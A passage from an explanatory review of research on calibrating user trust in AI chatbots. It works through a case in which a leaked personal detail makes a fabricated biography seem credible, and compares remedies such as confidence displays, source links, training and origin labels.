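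The difference from Vafa and colleagues' results may also come from the amount of evidence. Their participants saw a single answer, which was often not enough to change a belief about another subject, whereas Biswas and colleagues' participants saw ten results with feedback. Even then, people changed their estimates within a task by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required, given their own starting assumptions. If Anna reacted to the accordions in the same way, and the detail had not leaked, her trust would rise less than the detail justified. But the successes in that study were ordinary, and a striking detail might have a larger effect.

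### Facts about one person

Anna's case depends on whether people assume that different questions about one person take the same knowledge to answer. They probably do, because that is usually true when a human is answering. A colleague who knows that Reyle restores accordions has probably talked to him, and would almost certainly know what he does for a living. By human standards, the question about his hobby is harder than the one about his profession. The reverse could be true for a chatbot if Anna had mentioned the hobby earlier in the conversation and the system had no information about his work.

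None of these experiments tested whether trust spreads in that way. Vafa and colleagues used separate test questions, and Biswas and colleagues used separate tasks. The posts in *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* mixed true and false claims, but participants rated each post as a whole. Bell and Loftus's mock jurors seem to have carried trust from one part of a witness's memory to another, but they were judging a human rather than an AI.

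If Anna does project human knowledge onto the chatbot, the accordion detail should raise her trust in some claims more than others. It should make her most confident that Reyle is an engineer, since anyone who knew his hobby would probably know his job. It should raise her trust in the claim about the fine less, because even a friend might not have heard about something Reyle would want to hide. It could still make that claim more believable indirectly, because a fine for falsifying a safety inspection is easier to believe if he is an engineer.

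## Telling users how reliable the system is

If the accordions have made Anna too ready to believe the claim about the fine, telling her how often the chatbot is right might help. Researchers tested this kind of remedy long before chatbots existed, mostly on systems that gave an operator one recommendation at a time. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 publications, the earliest from 1992, on attempts to match people's trust to what a system could do. Participants screened bags for dangerous objects, rode in simulated self-driving cars and planned military missions. All the experiments took place online or in a laboratory, and only two of the publications dealt with medicine.

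Some researchers told people about the system's reliability and weaknesses before they used it, or let them practise with it first. Others showed confidence levels, warnings or explanations during use, or told people afterwards how well they or the system had done.

Researchers most often used a weak test of whether trust was calibrated: whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Someone who puts 95% trust in a system that is right 80% of the time, and 75% in one that is right 40% of the time, passes this test while overtrusting both. Eighteen publications used a stricter method, which measures reliance rather than trust, by comparing what people did with the best they could have done. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or leave the job to an automated aid, and the aid's reliability determined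 how many images they should have left to it.

Without help, people generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones. But some studies found that they still trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little, and were slow to adjust when a system changed. A system that dropped from perfect to 80% reliability seemed worse to them than one that had been at 80% all along. Showing users confidence levels and reliability updates often helped, but sometimes made more work for them, and Wischnewski and colleagues concluded that transparency was "no panacea". In the newer experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved people's reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

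Wischnewski and colleagues also point out that some things, such as a good reputation or a humanlike appearance, raise trust without making a system more reliable. A leaked detail is another example. None of the surveyed interventions targeted such a detail, so they would help Anna only if information about reliability outweighed the detail.

### Stated accuracy

The simplest statement about accuracy is the notice under many chat windows that AI can make mistakes. In the survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents rated such general warnings poorly. Most already knew that AI makes mistakes, and they preferred specific advice such as "double-check for accuracy". Their preferences about wording may not predict what people do. Anna also can't learn from the general notice whether to expect one false claim in two or one in a hundred.

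A number is more informative, but people may not act on it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants got 37% of difficult questions right on their own. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants still got only 49.8% right, and adding explanations made no difference. If the AI was about as accurate as usual, they could have done far better by copying every answer. The reported statistics imply that only about 27 people took part, but the shortfall is large. The participants relied on the AI too little, which is the opposite of Anna's problem.

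What people see a system do can also override what they are told about it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people who were given false information about a system's reliability soon disregarded it and went by the results they saw. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams, and they used it less when they saw more errors. Errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones, although human projection would lead one to expect that. Seeing results protects people from a false accuracy figure when they can tell right results from wrong ones, but Anna has seen only one result, which was correct.

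Even if Anna saw an accurate reliability figure and believed it, the figure would not correct the mistake that a leaked detail causes. In the earlier worked example, her confidence in an unchecked claim rose from 60% to 87% because she overlooked the leak. A notice that the chatbot gets 60% of such claims right would match her initial confidence, so she would still end up at 87%.

The figure could also increase misplaced trust if it covered all kinds of questions. If Anna knew that about 95% of a chatbot's claims in ordinary use were correct, she might believe the claim about the fine more firmly, although the chatbot's answers about obscure people are probably much less accurate.

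Telling users about a system's particular strengths and weaknesses should be more useful. Khastgir and colleagues, whose work is in the 2023 survey, told people what a self-driving car could and could not do. This increased trust in both a more capable and a less capable car, but it also reduced accidents with the less capable one, so the extra trust did not make people careless. The equivalent for Anna would be a notice that the chatbot often invents the careers of people who are not well known. That would lower her initial confidence in the claim about the fine, though she still would not know where the chatbot got the detail about the accordions.

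### Examples of good and bad performance

Showing people examples might teach them more than a percentage. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom and an AI that assessed photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Everyone learned the system's overall accuracy. One group then saw no examples, and three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. All five groups then rated 15 predictions.

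Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no difference to their trust or to how well that trust matched the AI's performance. Compared with no examples, the demonstration with altered photographs had a small, inconsistent effect on some measures. On average, participants rated their trust in the predictions at 70% and estimated the AI's accuracy at 72%.

There was also no evidence that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues conclude that even experience with a system doesn't always calibrate trust. But only the researchers knew which predictions were right, so participants, like Jones and colleagues' students without feedback, had no way to learn from the system's record.

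The researchers also concluded that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. This may be partly because they measured calibration as the gap between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on that person's set of cases. That gap can change while trust stays the same. For example, someone who rates the AI at 70% whatever cases they see has no gap if it scores 70% on those cases, but a 20-point gap if it scores 50%. The set of cases accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's trust during the task, but about 31% of the variation in the gap.

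### Confidence displays

A confidence display attaches a percentage or label to each recommendation to help users tell good recommendations from bad ones, which an overall accuracy rate can't do. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter compared the two methods among pilots using an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of those who saw the current confidence rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

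*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the quality of confidence labels matters. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, and then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. It was the wrong way round on seven and medium on five.

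The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence labels matched its accuracy, but by only 2 when the labels were reversed. When the AI was wrong, participants were much more likely to give up a right answer for its wrong one if it was labelled highly confident than if it was labelled unconfident. The researchers' index of this error was 0.46 with the high-confidence label and 0.14 with the low-confidence one. When the AI was right but labelled unconfident, participants who started with a wrong answer ended with a wrong answer more often than they adopted the right one.

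The 20-point gain is probably more than a real system could achieve. A system is normally called well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, but in this experiment a fitting label effectively revealed whether the answer was right. The different kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gain may come from the puzzles.

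*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the less encouraging result that confidence labels did not improve users' decisions overall. In the study, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half the students saw the aid labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident on each mission. When the label showed lower confidence, these students took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice.

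An accurate confidence label does not always help a user decide. Suppose an aid is right 85% of the time when highly confident and 65% of the time when somewhat confident. A user with only two options and no time to check should follow the aid in both cases, because even 65% is better than the 35% chance that the other option is right. The lower label helps only if it prompts her to check and she can find the error. In the same experiment, students did make better decisions when the display explained how the aid had weighed fuel, speed and route conditions, which gave them something to check.

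People do not always pay attention to confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, found that the displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they changed their answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which confidence scores had little effect on trust, while a model's stated and observed accuracy had more.

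### Confidence in each claim

A single confidence label would help little with Anna's answer, because one of its claims is true and five are false. A "high" label would add to the effect of the accordions. If the label were "low", Anna might conclude that the system was too cautious, because she would know that the accordions were correct. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) objects to scoring whole answers for this reason, and proposes scoring each claim instead.

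The method splits an answer into separate claims that someone could verify. It generates several answers to see whether each claim keeps coming up, and it asks the model to check its own claims. It then adjusts the resulting scores to match how often such claims turn out to be true. In tests on six models, it made the scores more accurate for ordinary factual questions. It worked less well on questions with a false premise, such as "Why was Tomas Reyle fined?", which Anna might ask next.

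Of the methods considered here, scoring each claim comes closest to what Anna needs. If she had mentioned the accordions earlier in the conversation, the chatbot would probably repeat them in every new answer, while it might replace the fine with a different scandal each time. The accordions would then get a high score and the fine a low one. But a fabrication that the model keeps repeating, like the false biography that Fan and colleagues described, would also get a high score.

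A false claim may also get a reassuringly high score, even when the scores rank the claims well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a check of 100 claims from biographies, in which the evidence supported 83 claims, contradicted five and did not settle 12. The average confidence was 92% for supported claims and 83% for contradicted ones. A randomly chosen supported claim had a higher score than a randomly chosen contradicted one about 88% of the time, so the ranking was informative, although five contradicted claims are too few for a reliable estimate. But a score of 83% next to the claim about the fine would hardly make Anna suspicious unless she knew that 83% was low for this system.

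A display that picks out the most doubtful claims avoids this problem. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of marking long AI answers. One labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, listed specific doubtful points in order of priority and explained what might be wrong with each. Eighteen people used both, with a different answer each time, and could make five checks per answer. They made an average of 1.75 checks on passages without errors when using sentence labels, and 0.13 when using U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in about 22 minutes instead of 29.

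Users complained that the plain labels marked too many sentences, but U-Lens did not clearly help them judge the points they checked more accurately. They judged 72.5% of the points correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Six people also worried that focusing on marked passages would fragment their reading or lead them to neglect the rest. If a system failed to mark the fine, the missing mark might make Anna less likely to question the fine.

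To prepare for this experiment, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to read AI answers and highlight anything doubtful. Very specific details often made them suspicious, which conflicts with the view that specific wording persuades people. The difference may arise because they had been told to look for doubtful material. The researchers had also chosen topics that people would recognise but not know in detail, so few of those details would have been hits. Anna knew that the accordions were real, so that detail probably reassured her instead of making her suspicious.

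### Practice with immediate feedback

If a system's confidence scores are too high, its users might learn to discount them. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had judged more common and how confident it was. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately found out if it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

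The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. In the standard group, the best rule was to accept answers with confidence above 50%. The best threshold was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. In the fourth group, the confidence scale was reversed, so low confidence meant the AI was probably right. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

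| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. The reversed scale was much harder for participants. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

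Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers for each participant, baseline trust (*b*) and sensitivity to the AI's confidence (*w*):

log-odds that the AI is right, in the participant's view = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a stated confidence of 50%, or even odds, becomes 0 and leaves only *b*. At the start *b* was about 0.6, so participants who saw a confidence of 50% thought the AI was about 65% likely to be right. In the model, both numbers change after each trial in proportion to the difference between what the participant expected and what happened. By the last trial with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9, so a typical participant who saw a confidence of 50% thought the AI was only about 13% likely to be right.

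This is the best evidence here that people can learn to correct a misleading signal, and it took a median of only nine minutes. But the signal was unusually clear. In every group except the reversed one, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 99% of the time. For the real language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested in 2024, the figure was 75% to 78%. Participants also received feedback on every trial and could not check answers themselves. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

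Under the model, feedback could also harm Anna, because a correct result raises baseline trust and the accordions are the only result she has. Practice would correct her trust only if it included the chatbot's false claims about people and she recognised a leaked detail as a different kind of success. The experiment with dots did not teach people to ask how the AI had got an answer right.

### Feedback about the user's own trust

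A system could instead watch for signs that a user trusts it too much or too little, and warn her. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), an Australian study, tested this in another task involving uncrewed vehicles. When participants trusted the advice too much or too little, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but a display with more information about the advice did, and it also sped up their decisions.

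By contrast, Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which a prompt appeared only when people were relying on a system too much or too little. They did better than people who saw information about the system's performance all the time. Well-timed prompts can work, but it is unclear why they worked in this study and not in the other.

The main difficulty with a chatbot would be knowing when to send the prompt. To warn Anna that she trusts the claim about the fine too much, the system would need to estimate both how firmly she believes it and how likely it is to be false. If it could estimate the likelihood of error well, it could mark the claim directly.

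### Experiencing failures in training

Training can deliberately include system failures, so that people experience them before anything is at stake. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this with a warning alone. The researchers trained engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with the help of an automated aid, which raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of the students, it also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

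In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group overlooked it. The warned students had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training. The analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the first difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

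For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Training with missed faults made no difference. Students who caught the error had generally checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly, looking up 89% of the relevant readings compared with 49% for the others. But about a fifth of those who accepted the false diagnosis had looked up every reading needed to show that it was wrong.

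Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite kind of training. Students who had experienced false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely for faults when the aid reported nothing. In both experiments, people learned to distrust the function that had failed and continued to trust the other one. Lee and See would call this high functional specificity. It is often desirable, but it means that a training course has to include each kind of failure that matters. But Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which the failure of one subsystem lowered trust in the whole system.

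The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to depend on an automated aid even when it is wrong. The spacecraft experiment is compatible with this, since training reduced but did not eliminate one kind of error and had no effect on another.

If training is as specific as these experiments suggest, showing Anna a chatbot's invented court cases or bad arithmetic might not make her doubt a biography that contains a correct detail. She would need to practise on answers like the one about Reyle, in which a detail she recognises comes from her own earlier message and the rest is invented. She would also need to find out afterwards which claims were false and where the true one came from. None of these experiments used such material.

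## Getting users to check the answer in front of them

Anna gets training and accuracy figures before she asks about Reyle, so they can't address the detail about the accordions in particular. Other interventions apply to the answer in front of her. Some make her stop and think before she accepts it, and others give her something to check it against.

### Making users think first

Hospitals use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt doctors' snap judgements, an approach called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. For each photographed meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recommended replacements, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

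In the forcing versions, participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's recommendation, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. In other versions, the recommendation and an explanation appeared immediately, or there was no AI.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
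| Chose the right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong recommendations, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. Scores across all meals were about the same with and without forcing, so participants must have done slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient on roughly 67% of those meals with forcing, compared with 72% without. On a harder measure, which also required the best replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26% with forcing, but this drop could be due to chance.

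Participants found the forcing versions more complex, and those who trusted and liked a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the versions that worked. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing did more on the harder measure for people who enjoy hard thinking than for those who don't, but both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient.

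Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer gives users little protection on its own. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of the 203 right answers they had started with (46%), a similar rate to the 200 of 481 wrong answers they corrected when it was right (42%).

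Participants then saw the suggestion again with one of six aids, such as an explanation or the AI's confidence. One aid was a set of questions from the AI prompting them to reflect on its suggestion. These questions did not significantly improve accuracy, and they scored highest on the researchers' measure of how much information an aid makes people process. Only 18 people used each aid, so the experiment may have missed a moderate benefit from the questions.

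Asking users a question helps only if they know something relevant to it. Anna has no view on whether Reyle paid a fine, so making her guess first would only give her a guess to defend. Asking whether she has ever typed the word "accordions" could help, because she knows the answer.

He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, tested a more thorough check with 233 people. Participants judged claims that combined several facts, such as one about a trade agreement and its members. Some verified each component against documents before judging the whole claim. This helped when the AI's advice was misleading but did not improve results overall, and the researchers warn that it can lead people to reject good advice. Also asking participants to consider how useful each document was made results worse, probably because of the extra mental effort. Checking all six claims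 about Reyle this way might tire Anna before she reached the one that could harm him.

### Warnings that depend on the user's trust

Interruptions may be more tolerable if they come only when the user needs them. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, people reported their trust in an AI assistant after every problem. The assistant added reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8 out of 10, and reasons in the answer's favour when trust was below 5.

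In one test, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. When their trust was high, people using the adaptive version switched to 42% of the wrong answers they had initially disagreed with, compared with 56% for people using the ordinary version. When their trust was low, they rejected 44% of the right ones, compared with 65% for the ordinary version. These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because the reasons added by the adaptive version could also have changed who had high or low trust later in the session.

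A compulsory ten-second pause after the AI's answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before its answer when trust was low, did not help. Timing also seems to matter for showing reasons against the AI's answer. Showing them with every answer helped less than showing them only when trust was high. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting users did worse if they saw these reasons every time than if they saw none.

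The method depends on knowing how much the user trusts the system. Participants reported their own trust, and they learned the right answer after each problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the course of the session instead, their best estimate correlated only about 0.5 with the reported trust and poorly identified moments of high and low trust. Anna asked one question, so a system would have almost nothing from which to estimate her trust. The most useful warning for her would be that she may have supplied the accordions herself, and giving that warning requires information about the detail rather than about her trust.

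### Links to sources

Links let a user check a claim without knowing anything about the subject. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was wrong half the time, and nobody received feedback. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's.

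| | Neither | Explanation only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Theta wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But chatbots usually explain their answers, and participants still accepted 77% of the wrong ones when they had both an explanation and links. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so overreliance may be lower on easier questions.

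Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link ended with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Those who opened a link also spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. Since participants decided when to open a link, the links may not account for the whole difference. The researchers had confirmed that the linked pages were real and relevant, so the links were better than a chatbot's might be.

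Outside such experiments, people seem to check even less. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* found that 900 American adults, whose browsing was tracked in March 2025, clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. Many of those searches were probably too trivial to check. But in Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 students seldom used the references even when asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, and students clicked only about 12% of them.

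Links can increase trust even when readers don't open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding links increased trust in the results, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. Ding and colleagues had found a smaller rise for random citations, but 83 of their 197 participants with citations looked at an address at least once. These studies suggest that links raise trust by default, and that they help readers correct that trust only if the readers look at them.

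In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in an experiment with 5,151 people. Labels showing sources or the AI's confidence slightly changed how people saw a chatbot's answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Anna may never learn whether her answer is right, so her first impression could last. In interviews for the same study, one person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

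A link beside the wrong claim could even make Anna's position worse. Suppose the chatbot links its claim about the accordions to an accordion club's website. She opens the page, finds Reyle's name and feels she has checked the answer, but she has only confirmed the one thing she already knew.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations happened to contain a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with the three contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Because there were only three such questions, something else about them could explain part of the gap.

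A smaller study by the same researchers shows how a contradiction can help users check an answer. They watched 16 people answer questions using ChatGPT. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, and noticed that ChatGPT had dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. After three more exchanges about the individual facts, the participant reached the right answer.

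Asking ChatGPT again was usually less helpful. The researchers had participants follow up on their questions, for example by asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. The final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, while participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Repetition is weak evidence that an answer is correct, since a model can also repeat a fabrication, like the false biography in Fan and colleagues' study.

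The claims in Anna's answer about the engineer, the bridges and the safety inspection don't contradict one another. A chatbot could run a separate query on each claim, as Fan and colleagues did, and show her where the new answers differed. Kim and colleagues' experiment covered only contradictions within one answer, so it didn't test how users would respond to such a display.

### Teaching people the trick

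Another approach is to teach people how false claims persuade. Guo, Ye and colleagues did this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (October 2026). They used AI to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims, and sorted the strategies into 13 types, including appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy. They then divided 749 American adults into groups and gave each group a different briefing. The full briefing described the strategies and how they combine, gave people three claims to practise on, and reminded them that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false.

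Each participant rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven were true, and the other 13 were false claims written by an AI model. The main measure was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which is not a significant difference. The gain was 0.42 points for unfamiliar topics, though the estimate ranges from almost zero to 0.80, and it was close to zero for familiar topics.

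The title therefore overstates the main result, but the researchers had planned in advance the test that found a gain on unfamiliar topics, where people most need help. Belief in true claims also stayed the same, so the briefing did not simply make people more suspicious. The reminder may be important for preventing that, because when the researchers gave similar briefings to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the strategies without the reminder lowered its ratings of true claims and left its ratings of false ones unchanged.

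This briefing would probably do little for Anna, because her answer reads like an entry in a staff directory and doesn't appeal to fear or conspiracy. She needs to know about a different technique, but none of the experiments described here taught people about Barnum statements or cold reading and then tested how they judged an AI answer. The nearest evidence comes from Wiseman and Morris's first experiment, in which believers remembered more of the clues to a trick after they learned that the "psychic" was a magician. But Hyman came to believe in palm reading even though he knew its methods from the start.

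Lessons about Barnum statements might even backfire. They would teach Anna to ask whether a description fits most people, and "restores antique accordions" doesn't fit most people. She could reasonably conclude that the system has real information about Reyle. A lesson about hot reading would suit her case better, because it would teach her to ask who might have supplied the detail. The examples would probably need to resemble her case, as with Bahner and colleagues' training.

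### Labels for details the user supplied

Anna might not need the lesson if the chatbot marked the detail for her. To help users tell leaked details from lucky ones, it could mark any personal detail that also appears in their earlier messages or stored profile. Next to the accordions, Anna would see "also in your message at 10:14" and could click to read it. Making the chatbot look less human, which reduced over-adoption in one of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, is a less direct remedy because it wouldn't show her where the accordions came from.

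This is feasible for details that come from the user's own words, since the software already sends the conversation and the saved notes to the model. Memorised details and lucky guesses would stay unmarked, because the software cannot look up a claim's origin inside the model.

This kind of label would give Anna the one fact missing from her reasoning. It should also cause less under-reliance than a general warning, because it doesn't suggest that anything in the answer is false.

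None of the experiments described here tested origin labels. Ibrahim and colleagues list many ways to reduce overreliance, including extra clicks, disclaimers and user education, but they don't list origin labels. The best evidence for the labels is Willison's experience with his "horoscope", which stopped impressing him once he reread his saved notes. But he is one unusually expert user, and he went looking for the notes himself.

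Labels could also mislead. If the chatbot had found the accordion club's website as well, a label pointing to Anna's message would make her discount real evidence, so "also in your message" is safer wording than "from your message". More worryingly, Anna might notice that the fine has no label and infer that the system had looked it up. A chatbot could reduce that risk by marking the fine "no source found", provided it had actually searched for one.

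### Checking the answer about Reyle

Anna can do much of this without a new interface. The check below follows from the reasoning about likelihood ratios, but none of the experiments described here tested it. It uses the same invented numbers as before, and again assumes that an ungrounded claim about a fine is never true and that Anna starts with even odds that the answer is grounded.

She first asks whether the chatbot could have guessed the detail about accordions or already had it. A guess is very unlikely. She searches the conversation for "accordion" and finds her request for gift ideas from twenty minutes earlier. If she had found nothing, she could have looked through her saved notes, or asked about Reyle again in a new conversation with the memory feature off. If the new answer didn't mention accordions, the detail had probably come from her.

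Next she counts the details that were wrong. So far she has found one correct detail and no wrong ones, but only because she could judge a single claim. The easiest claim to check next is Reyle's profession. The company directory lists him as an accountant, so the answer got it wrong. An ungrounded answer would get a claim like that wrong 70% of the time and a grounded one 10% of the time, so the mistake lowers the odds that the answer is grounded from 1:1 to 1:7.

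| What Anna knows | Answer is grounded | Claim about the fine is true |
|---|---|---|
| The accordions are correct, and she has forgotten her message | 95% | 85% |
| She supplied the accordions herself | 50% | 45% |
| She supplied them, and the profession is wrong | 13% | 11% |

Finally, she asks whether the claim that matters has its own source. She asks the chatbot for a page that reports the fine, opens whatever it links to, and looks for Reyle's name and the safety inspection. A page about accordions or another man called Reyle doesn't count. If she has time for only one of the three questions, it should be this one, because a reliable report of the fine would make the accordions irrelevant, and without one she has no good reason to ask her manager to keep Reyle off the project.
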